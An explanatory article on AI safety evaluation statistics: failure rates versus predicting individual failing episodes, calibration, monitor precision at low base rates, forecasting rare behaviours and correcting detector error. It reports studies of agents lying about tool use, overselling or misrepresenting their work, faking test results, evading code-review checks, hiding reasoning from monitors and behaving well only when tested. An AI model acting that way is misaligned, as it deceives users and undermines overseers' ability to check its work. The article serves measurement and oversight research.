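# Predicting Which AI Deployment Episodes Will Go Wrong, Compared with Estimating How Often They Do

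## What separates a failure rate from a prediction about one episode?

AI safety evaluations test an AI system for unwanted behaviour, either before its release or while people are using it. Most produce a rate, which is the number of bad results divided by the number of inputs tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), for example, uses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to test forecasts of how often GPT-5-series models would misbehave after launch. A developer can use such a rate to decide whether a model is fit for release, or to compare it with its predecessor. But a rate doesn't identify which conversation is going wrong, and someone has to know that to interrupt it. Similarly, life insurers can predict closely how many of their 50-year-old customers will die this year, but can say very little about which ones.

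### Terms, with a small count

An *episode* is one conversation or one agent task, from its first input to its last action. An agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a code editor or a browser to work through many steps. A *failure* is an episode that contains the unwanted behaviour someone is counting. Some researchers count lies or destructive commands, while others count unsolved tasks, though an agent that could not fix a bug has not misbehaved.

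Say a company runs 1,000 episodes and 10 of them fail. The *base rate*, the share of all episodes that fail, is 1%. A *monitor*, a system that reads each episode while it runs or afterward and scores or flags it, flags 28 episodes, of which 8 are failures and 20 are harmless. Its *sensitivity*, the share of failures that it flags, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Its *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless episodes that it flags, is 20 out of 990, or about 2%. Its *precision*, the share of flagged episodes that are failures, is 8 out of 28, or about 29%. Although the sensitivity is high and the false-positive rate is low, a reviewer who opens the flagged episodes will find mostly harmless ones, because harmless episodes are so much more common than failures.

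All three figures depend on the score at which the company raises a flag, but *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen non-failure, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two failures score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless episodes score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the failure scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

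*Individual risk* is the probability that a particular episode fails, given what is known about it at a stated moment. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated monitor gives each of 200 episodes a 10% risk, about 20 of them fail.

### Three systems that fail equally often

If three AI systems each handle 10,000 episodes and fail in about 100, an evaluator who only counts failures will see no difference between them.

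In the *even* system, every episode has the same 1% risk of failure, and chance alone determines which ones fail. For instance, a language model picks each word partly at random, and an unlucky pick can cause a failure. No amount of data would let anyone predict which episodes will fail, because at the start the 100 that will fail are no different from the 9,900 that won't.

In the *all-or-nothing* system, 100 episodes are certain to fail and the rest are certain not to. Perhaps one rare kind of request always triggers the bad behaviour. Anyone who identifies that kind of request can predict every failure with no false alarms.

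The *pocket* system has 1,000 episodes with a 10% risk of failure and 9,000 with none. A monitor that flags all 1,000 risky episodes catches every failure, but it also flags about 900 episodes that don't fail. Its precision is therefore about 10%, and no monitor could do better before the episodes run.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that benchmark accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails just as often but at random.

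A short formula puts a number on the difference. Let Y be 1 if an episode fails and 0 if it does not, and let p be its individual risk at the start. Then

Var(Y) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

where E is the average over all episodes and Var is the variance, a measure of spread. For an episode with risk p, the outcome has a variance of p(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest when p is one half. The average of these values is the variation that remains even for someone who knows every episode's risk. It is luck. Var(p) is the variation that arises because some episodes are riskier than others, and only this part is open to prediction. The total is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 in all three systems.

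| System | Risk per episode | Luck, E[p(1 − p)] | Spread of risk, Var(p) | Share of variance between episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1% for all | 0.0099 | 0 | 0% |
| All-or-nothing | 100% for one in a hundred, 0 for the rest | 0 | 0.0099 | 100% |
| Pocket | 10% for one in ten, 0 for the rest | 0.0090 | 0.0009 | 9% |

The 9% may seem low for a system whose failures all come from a tenth of its traffic. AUROC makes prediction on the same system look much better. A monitor that scored each episode by its true risk would rank every failure above the 9,000 episodes outside the pocket and level with the 900 harmless ones inside it. Its AUROC would be about 0.95, even though nine in ten of the episodes it flagged in the pocket would be harmless.

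The formula follows from the law of total variance, which Miller applied to language-model evaluations in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two parts prediction variance (the same model answers the same question differently on different tries) and data variance (some questions are harder than others). Researchers also report the share of the variance that lies between tasks, called the intraclass correlation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) compares two evaluations in which an agent solves 73% of its tasks. In the one with an intraclass correlation of 0.66, the tasks differ in difficulty and the agent behaves much the same on each try, while in the one with 0.30, the same task turns out differently from one try to the next.

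*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) found that differences between model-task pairs accounted for about 70% of the variance in outcomes in a collection of agent runs from 17 models. That is encouraging for predicting failures, but these failures were unsolved tasks and made up 58% of the runs. The variance in rare misbehaviour may be divided quite differently.

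### Calibrated and useless

A monitor can be well calibrated without being able to tell which episodes will fail. One that gives every episode a 1% risk is calibrated in each of the three systems, because about 1% of the episodes in each do fail, but its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) gives a similar example about weather. Where it rains every other day, a forecaster who always announces 50% is calibrated, and so is one who announces 0% or 100% and is always right. Dawid distinguishes them by looking only at the odd-numbered days. If those are the wet days, the first forecaster still announces 50% even though it rains on all of them.

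Höltgen (2026) writes in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that calibration gives "how many events will occur, without telling you which ones". That is enough for a gambler who makes the same bet a thousand times, but it is a poor basis for decisions that should differ from case to case. In Höltgen's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 1 unit and getting caught in the rain without one is a loss of 3, so carrying it is the better choice whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. If the forecaster gives the base rate every day, people will either always carry an umbrella or never carry one. Similarly, a company that forecasts a 1% chance of failure for every episode can only review all of them or none.

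Statisticians call the missing quality refinement, or sharpness. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013), building on work by DeGroot and Fienberg, splits a forecaster's expected score into a calibration part and a refinement part. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, shows this split in the three systems. The flat 1% forecast scores 0.0099 in each (0 is perfect). A forecaster who knew the true risks would score 0.0099 in the even system, 0.0090 in the pocket system and 0 in the all-or-nothing system, matching the luck terms in the table. These small numbers can mislead, because when failures are rare, even a forecaster with no ability to tell which episodes will fail gets a Brier score that looks excellent.

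### Before, during and after

An episode's risk of failure changes as it unfolds, so a claim to predict failures means little unless it specifies when the prediction is made. Before the episode, a forecaster has the request, the choice of model and tools, and perhaps the user's history. During the episode, a monitor can also read the steps taken so far, and may give a warning early enough for someone to step in. Afterwards, the outcome is fixed, and the task becomes detecting a failure from the finished record. Detection can still be hard because an agent's closing message may leave out some of what the agent did.

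Failures in the even system can't be predicted before an episode starts, but they can become predictable once it is under way. Suppose they all begin at step five, when the agent decides to fake a test result, and the harm comes at step twenty. Every episode starts with a 1% risk. From step five onward, a monitor that recognises the decision could raise the alarm with up to fifteen steps left to act. The later risks must still average 1% across all episodes, so partway through, perhaps 3% of episodes have a 30% risk and the others have a risk near 0.1%. Dawid gives the general rule that forecasts using more information scatter around forecasts using less.

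Confusing these moments can make a monitor look far better than it is. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate this with two programming tasks from Django, a web framework. The same agent tried each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other only once. A score that assigns each run its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, has an AUROC of 0.90 across the 20 runs, even though it uses no information from the run itself. Its *within-task AUROC*, which compares only failed and successful attempts at the same task by the same model, is 0.50, because all ten attempts at a task get the same score. The score can help decide which task should get a stronger model or more computing time, but it is useless for deciding whether to stop a run in progress.

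They also warn against testing a monitor at a set fraction of each run, such as the halfway point. That point can be located only after the run ends, so the test uses information that isn't available while the agent is still working. They place their own checkpoints after a fixed number of turns.

### What a probability for a single case means

The risk of a single episode is harder to pin down than a plain fact about it, such as its length. Suppose a coding agent is about to clean up a database for a long-standing customer. In the company's logs, 4% of database tasks failed, and 0.2% of this customer's tasks did. The new task belongs to both groups, so either rate could be taken as its risk, and the customer has no earlier database tasks to help decide between them.

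Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A case belongs to many groups with different rates, and the data don't determine which group to use. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the problem also arise for rival accounts of probability, though people often treat it as a difficulty only for those who define probability as a frequency. Narrowing the group doesn't solve the problem, because a group that matches the episode in every respect contains only that episode.

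Dawid gives the example of Sam, whose insurer wants to know his risk of dying within twelve months. The insurer can look up the death rate among people of Sam's age and sex who share his smoking, drinking and exercise habits. That rate is useful, but it changes with the characteristics chosen and ignores whatever else the insurer knows about Sam. A group's rate also doesn't show how risk varies within the group. Dawid and Peter Imrey write in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) that a group's risk is the average of its members' individual risks, which are unobserved. A 4% failure rate among database tasks could mean that each task has a 4% risk, or that one in twenty-five is certain to fail and the rest are certain to succeed.

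In a card game that the player wins 75% of the time, the chance of winning any single deal is also 75%. The outcome of that deal is uncertain, but a wide interval around the probability is a muddled way to express this. Hart, Michie and Cooke used such an interval in 2007, when they applied the group's figure to an individual deal with a much wider margin of error. They gave a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 76% for 10,000 deals, and one of 12% to 99% for a single deal. Dawid rejects the single-deal interval as a misuse of the method.

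Dawid tentatively concludes that risk is relative to information, and he denies that individual cases have objective risks. Forecasts can still be tested against outcomes, on any group of cases that an examiner can select using the same information the forecaster had. Two forecasters who pass every such test must come to agree in the long run. But this result does not determine a probability for any single case, and no general method guarantees forecasts that will pass every test.

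This is less of a problem for a company with millions of episodes than for a parole board with one prisoner. If one monitor gives each of 5,000 episodes a 2% risk of failure and another gives each an 8% risk, the company can wait and count the failures. About 100 failures would refute the 8% estimate, about 400 would refute the 2% estimate, and any other number would count against at least one of them. The company can't check the estimates this way for the database job alone, because a single job doesn't provide a failure rate.

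### Replaying an episode

A researcher can measure an AI model's individual risk by starting the same task again from the same point, as many times as the budget allows. This isn't possible for Sam, who can live a given year only once.

Dawid comes close to the idea with the example of Karl, a student who may retake his statistics exam without limit. Karl's failure rate over all his attempts is one candidate for his risk of failing, and no data about other students would change it. But Karl remembers his earlier attempts, and if each failure lowers his confidence and makes the next one more likely, the retakes affect the rate they were meant to measure. A model restarted from a saved state carries nothing over from earlier runs. Wang draws the same contrast, noting that language models can produce independent answers to one question, whereas people cannot fully forget their earlier thoughts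 and doctors cannot undo a treatment to try again.

Replaying episodes from the same starting point would distinguish the three imaginary systems. In the even system, every starting point fails in about one rerun out of a hundred. In the all-or-nothing system, each starting point fails either every time or never. In the pocket system, one starting point in ten fails in about a tenth of its reruns, and the others never fail. But ten reruns without a failure are weak evidence of safety, because an episode with a 1% risk would produce that result 90% of the time, and one with a 10% risk would do so 35% of the time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure similar to the failure rate across reruns, the probability that a single query produces a given behaviour, which it calls the elicitation probability.

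Researchers still have to decide what "the same starting point" includes. The model version and its settings are easy to hold fixed, but a user's later messages are harder because they depend on what the model said. Agents also rely on files, databases and websites that may have changed since the original run. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* treats tool-heavy agent work as especially challenging because the researchers have to simulate that outside state. Researchers can also restart a run from different steps to trace how the risk rises, as recent experiments on agents have begun to do. Rerunning every live episode a hundred times would take far too much compute, so replay is mainly useful for measuring risk on a sample of episodes. A developer can then use those measurements to check a monitor that needs less compute.

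## How well can the overall failure rate be estimated?

### When a test finds no failures

An evaluator who runs 1,000 episodes and sees 20 failures can estimate that the true failure rate is probably between 1.2% and 3.1%. Seeing no failures makes the rate harder to estimate, because a true rate of zero is seldom believable, but it still rules out high rates. If every episode fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that none of n episodes fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So if n independent episodes produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*.

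If 1,000 episodes contain no failures, that shows only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. Lowering that bound to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 episodes without a failure. A single failure in n episodes raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to a sample of 100,000 conversations. A behaviour has to occur in about 0.003% of conversations for such a sample to have a 95% chance of containing at least one case.

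Someone also has to notice a failure when it appears in the sample. OpenAI's researchers looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 ChatGPT replies and assumed that their audit would find any kind that appeared at least ten times. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* calculates that, if there are up to ten new kinds and the researchers accept a 5% chance of missing any of them, the audit can rule out only kinds that occur in more than about 2.9 of every 100,000 replies. The rule of three would have given a bound nearly seven times lower, but it assumes that a single case is enough for the audit to detect a new kind.

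The bound also depends on the episodes being independent. If 300,000 episodes come from 3,000 customers who each send the same request a hundred times, they may provide little more evidence about other customers than 3,000 episodes would. The bound applies only to the kind of traffic that the evaluator sampled.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Most safety tests contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while a popular model answers billions. Jones and colleagues try to forecast failures at that larger scale by getting more information out of each test query. A pass-or-fail test can't distinguish a query with a 1 in 50 chance of producing a harmful reply from one with a 1 in a million chance if both happen to produce safe replies. Their method measures this chance, called the query's elicitation probability, p, and uses the highest values in the test set to forecast the highest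 values in a much larger set.

The first step is to convert each probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A probability of 1 in a million has a score of −2.63, 1% has −1.53, and 50% has 0.37. The scores keep the queries in the same order but are easier to extrapolate than the raw probabilities.

The reason comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that for these scores it is the Gumbel distribution. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. In the far tail of a Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of S falls in a straight line:

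log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here a is negative, because higher scores are rarer. The researchers estimate a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test.

Now let Q(n) be the score that only one query in n exceeds. By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, and the logarithm of 1/n is −log n, so

−log n = aQ(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The paper prints log n − b in the last line, but this is a sign error because the previous line leads to log n + b. The final step converts the score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

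Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities above 0.06% (a score of −2.0) and the top 0.1% have probabilities above 1.1% (a score of −1.5). Then a is about −4.6 and b about −13.8, and every tenfold increase in queries raises the highest expected score by 0.5. The highest-scoring query in 100,000 should therefore score about −0.5, which means it would produce the behaviour about 19% of the time, even though the developer saw nothing worse than about 1% in testing. With the misprinted sign, the formula would give 99.6% for that query. It would also put the threshold for the top 1% at 98%, where the test found 0.06%.

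The fitted tail supports forecasts of the highest failure probability of any query in a deployment, the share of queries whose failure probability exceeds some threshold, and the chance of at least one failure when users send each query once. If pᵢ is the failure probability of query i, this last chance is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). It can be high even when every query is very unlikely to fail. For example, if each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

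Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of them and used it to forecast results for larger sets, mostly of 10,000 to 90,000. They mainly measured the probability of one specified harmful answer, or of a key word in it, because calculating that probability took less computing time than sampling thousands of replies.

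The baseline method fits a normal curve to all the scores in the test, which assumes that the negative logarithms of the probabilities are log-normal. It infers the tail from average queries, whereas the Gumbel method uses only the highest scores. The table gives each method's average error in powers of ten, with the equivalent factor in brackets.

| Forecast | Gumbel method | Log-normal baseline |
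|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst query | 1.7 (50 times) | 2.4 (250 times) |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 (6 times) | 3.7 (5,000 times) |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 (20 times) | 2.5 (300 times) |

The forecasts missed by a factor of 50 on average, but many of the probabilities were tiny, and the average difference between the forecast and actual probabilities was below 0.02. Forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. The Gumbel method's errors were also safer, since it underestimated the worst query's risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline.

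In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, the researchers sampled up to 500 replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any reply that contained the key word. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, and they correctly predicted whether the worst query would exceed 50% in three cases out of four. The method also worked when the researchers varied the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecast for the worst prompt was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. However, a choice between two written options is weak evidence of what an agent would do with real tools.

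These results all depend on the test queries and the deployment queries coming from the same distribution. The experiments met this condition because the researchers drew both sets of queries from a single pool. Real users, however, change their habits when a new model arrives, and people trying to misuse it learn from their failed attempts. The fit also uses only ten points, so an unusual test set can change the slope of the line. The largest deployments in the experiments were about a thousand times the size of the test set. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold for billions of queries, but they could not check this at that scale.

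### Making rare failures happen more often

*Importance sampling* is another way to estimate a small probability without waiting for the event to happen. The researcher alters the model so that it fails often, samples replies from the altered version, and multiplies each harmful reply by a weight, which is the reply's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of replies sampled. For example, if 50 of 500 replies from the altered model are harmful, and the original model was one-thousandth as likely to write each of them, the estimated failure rate for the original is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000.

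*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates probabilities of about that size with 500 samples, creating the unsafe version by steering the model's internal activations. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) alters the model's weights instead, and measures events as rare as 1 in a billion. For certain events rarer than 1 in 10 million, this second method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even after accounting for the training of the altered model. Its estimates for events this rare were still rough, with 95% of repeated estimates falling within a factor of about 16 of the true value. The models were also small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters, because checking such estimates takes an enormous number of samples.

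The altered model may fail in only one of the several ways the original can. If the original can delete a database by two routes and the altered model takes only the first, most estimates will leave out the second route and come out too low. Both methods also start from a fixed prompt, so they measure the risk for that prompt alone. To get an overall rate, a developer would have to repeat the measurement across a representative sample of prompts.

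The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, wants to estimate such risks without having to find a failing input. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes doing this by analyzing the structure of the network. Suppose an action counts as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all active at once, and each is active on 1 input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling in practice. But if one hidden cause activates all 20 together, the probability could be as high as 1 in 100. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how well the method models the relationships between features.

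This approach is attractive because it might expose a deceptive model, one that behaves well whenever it classifies a situation as a likely test. Such a model would sometimes misclassify a test as real use, so its chance of catastrophic behaviour under test would be higher than a harmless model's, even if testers never saw it happen. So far this is mostly a research programme, and the Alignment Research Center had not yet found a method that outperformed importance sampling in its experiments.

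### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* deals with more common failures and, unlike the other methods, compares its forecasts with what users later encountered. The researchers take recent conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast. After the release, they apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

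Their 1.3 million conversations came from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts for 20 behaviours, including hateful content, invented facts and lies about using tools. They filed the first version before the release in March. After making the simulator more realistic, they filed revised forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

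OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast is about 15 or 7. Errors in the tail were roughly ten times larger. The table shows some of the full paper's results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. GPT-5.2 was the previous model in the study.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
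|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple. It did badly on calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser as a calculator and presents this as a web search. This behaviour was 21 times as common as forecast, and its rate rose although the simulation had predicted a fall.

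A much simpler method, assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2, did about as well overall as the simulation. It scored better on 9 of the 20 behaviours, and the simulation's average score was no better (p = 0.66). The old rate is hard to beat because rates often change little from one model to the next. The simulation had the smaller error for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need to know about these larger changes, but nobody can tell in advance which behaviours will have them.

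OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, predicted changes less accurately than the simulation. Of 13 large changes in disallowed content across three releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 and the difficult prompts 7. Difficult prompts help find weaknesses, but they don't measure how often users encounter those weaknesses.

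Errors can arise because the simulated environment differs from the real product or because people use the new model differently from the old one. The researchers separated these causes by simulating GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The users' messages were then the right ones, so a large gap between the simulated and actual rates pointed to the environment, which was the main cause of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulator, whereas they have no control over what users will ask.

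The true rate itself changes over time. For a typical behaviour, it varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt during those weeks may explain part of the weekly variation. The figures are also rates per reply. If a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies and conversations average five replies, as many as 50 in 100,000 conversations could contain it, or far fewer if the bad replies cluster in the same conversations.

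Agents can't safely repeat their tool calls on live systems, so to replay about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees, the researchers used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. To make the responses realistic, they gave this simulator the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it then stood, a database of earlier tool calls, and read-only access to some network services. They then used a second model to distinguish simulated runs from real ones. It picked the simulated run as the real one 11.6% of the time with the basic simulator and 49.5% with all the additions, almost the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, the misbehaviour rates were also close to the real ones. These results show that the simulation is realistic, which is necessary for a good forecast of a new agent's behaviour but does not guarantee one.

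Outside researchers have no access to private conversations, so OpenAI repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Estimates from about 100,000 of these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly ranked two models by their rate of a given behaviour about 64% of the time. Sheahan and Carroll found that WildChat worked much worse for the six behaviours most connected with agents, where the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Old chats contain few of the long, tool-based tasks in which those failures occur.

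OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. By the rule of three, an evaluator would need about 600,000 messages for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case at that rate. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations.

### Measuring failures in coding sessions

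A rate is also easier to measure once people are using the system. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports a study by the research organisation Transluce of about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. The study looked for two kinds of failure. *Overselling* is when an agent gives the user a false impression of how complete or well tested its work is. *Monitor evasion* is when an agent weakens or skips a check on its work without permission, such as by turning off a required review before merging its code.

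A language model, Claude Opus 5, read each session and classified whether the behaviour was present and whether it was severe. A severe case had to be flagrant, such as inventing a record of human approval, or have serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into a live product. The results differed sharply between the two collections.

| Sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
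|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Transluce's own | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

Transluce's researchers tested the judge on 100 randomly chosen sessions, spot-checked those it labelled severe, and rewrote its instructions. They also compared its labels with hand labels for a small set of sessions. Finally, they had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, make the best case that each severe flag was wrong and decide whether to overturn it. The researchers reviewed the disagreements themselves.

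These checks were designed mainly to remove false alarms. They are much less informative about missed failures, because 100 random sessions would contain only about two severe cases of each kind. Zhang reports neither a sensitivity nor a false-positive rate for the judge. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* acknowledges that lies of omission were hard to detect, because the judge had to check the whole session for something that wasn't there. The researchers also labelled a case severe only when the session record was enough to prove it, so the rates are probably somewhat too low.

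One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion, possibly because that user's projects had explicit rules about code review. Agents can evade checks only where checks exist, so the rate depends heavily on how many projects have them. The 1.9% figure describes these sessions reasonably well, but we can learn less from them about coding agents in general than we could from 4,990 independent sessions. The gap between the two collections also suggests that the figure is a limited guide to coding agents in general. We can't use the study to rank models either, because each one handled a different set of tasks.

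### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Both OpenAI and Transluce count failures with an automated grader that makes mistakes. The estimated failure rate can still be surprisingly accurate if researchers know how often the grader errs.

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and it flags 2.58% of episodes. Let r be the true failure rate. The detector flags 80% of the failures and 1% of everything else, so

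0.0258 = 0.80r + 0.01(1 − r)

and r is 0.0158/0.79, or 2%. In general,

true rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

This is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, named after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who described it in 1978 for medical screening tests.

In 100,000 episodes, 2,000 of them failures, the same detector flags 1,600 of the failures and 980 of the 98,000 harmless episodes. About 38% of its 2,580 flags are wrong, and it misses 400 failures. The corrected rate is still exactly right, because the correction uses only the number of mistakes of each kind, not which episodes they affect. It therefore doesn't help a reviewer decide what to do about a particular flagged episode.

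The correction needs accurate values for the detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate. If the sensitivity is really 60%, the same 2.58% flag rate implies a failure rate of 2.7%. An error in sensitivity multiplies the estimate by roughly the same factor whether failures are common or rare. An error in the false-positive rate instead shifts the estimate by a nearly fixed amount, which matters little when failures are common but can exceed the failure rate itself when they are rare.

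If researchers check 10,000 harmless episodes by hand and the detector flags 100 of them, the estimated false-positive rate is 1%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8% to 1.2%. For the detector that flags 2.58% of episodes, this puts the corrected failure rate between about 1.75% and 2.25%, which is precise enough for most purposes. If the true failure rate is instead 1 in 10,000, the detector flags 1.008% of episodes, and almost all of those flags are false. Correcting with a false-positive rate of 0.8% then gives a failure rate of 0.26%, which is 26 times the true rate. Correcting with 1.2% gives −0.24%, which is impossible. Running the detector on more episodes doesn't help, because the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate.

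The judge in Transluce's study flagged at most about 0.1% of Transluce's own sessions as severe, so its false-positive rate there was at most about 0.1%, even if every flag was wrong. If the same limit held for the public sessions, false positives could explain only a small part of the 1.8% and 1.9%. But the public sessions may have contained more situations that the judge could mistakenly flag. If the false-positive rate were 1% and the sensitivity 80%, the 1.9% would fall to 1.1%.

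OpenAI's forecasts face a similar difficulty, because many of its rates are below 50 in 100,000. The researchers used the same grader before and after the release, so the comparison measures how well they predicted the grader's flags. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 10 of every 100,000 harmless replies, and the true failure rate is 3 in 100,000 but the forecast was 1. The predicted flag rate would be about 11 in 100,000 and the observed rate about 13, so the forecast would look close even though the true failure rate was three times as high as predicted.

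A detector may also be less sensitive to one model's failures than to another's, which makes comparisons between models less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. If that made Astra's failures harder to spot, part of the drop could come from lower sensitivity. Much of the improvement may be real, since Astra also did better in other alignment tests, but the number of flags alone can't show whether a model behaves better or is just harder to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability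 in every setting.

Checking more episodes by hand would narrow the uncertainty, but the number required rises quickly as failures become rarer. Researchers would have to check about four million harmless episodes to measure a false-positive rate near 1% to within 0.01 percentage points, a margin as large as a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. At that failure rate, a random sample of four million episodes would contain about 400 failures, so researchers could estimate the rate by counting them, without using the detector.

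## What happens to an accurate detector when failures are rare?

When 2% of episodes failed, 38% of the detector's flags were false alarms. That share would be far higher if failures were rarer, even with the same sensitivity and false-positive rate. A monitor can therefore do very well in testing, and almost all the episodes it sends to reviewers can still be harmless.

### Nine real alerts and a thousand false ones

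Suppose a million episodes contain 10 failures, and a monitor has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 9 of the 10 failures and about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless episodes. Only 9 of its about 1,009 alerts are real, so its precision is 0.9%.

The same calculation works for any base rate. Let b be the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. Flagged failures make up b × s of all episodes, and flagged harmless episodes make up (1 − b) × f, so

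precision = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. The table shows the results for the same monitor at five base rates.

| Base rate | Real alerts per million episodes | False alerts per million episodes | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
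| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.09% |

The number of real alerts falls from row to row, while the number of false alerts hardly changes because nearly all episodes are harmless in every case.

The rule is easier to use with odds, the number of failures per harmless episode. An alert multiplies the odds by s/f, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. Here the ratio is 0.9/0.001, or 900, so an alert raises the odds from about 1 to 100,000 to about 9 to 1,000. The alert is very informative, even though it is still probably false. Precision reaches 50% only when there is at least one failure for every 900 harmless episodes.

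### When ignoring the test gives fewer errors

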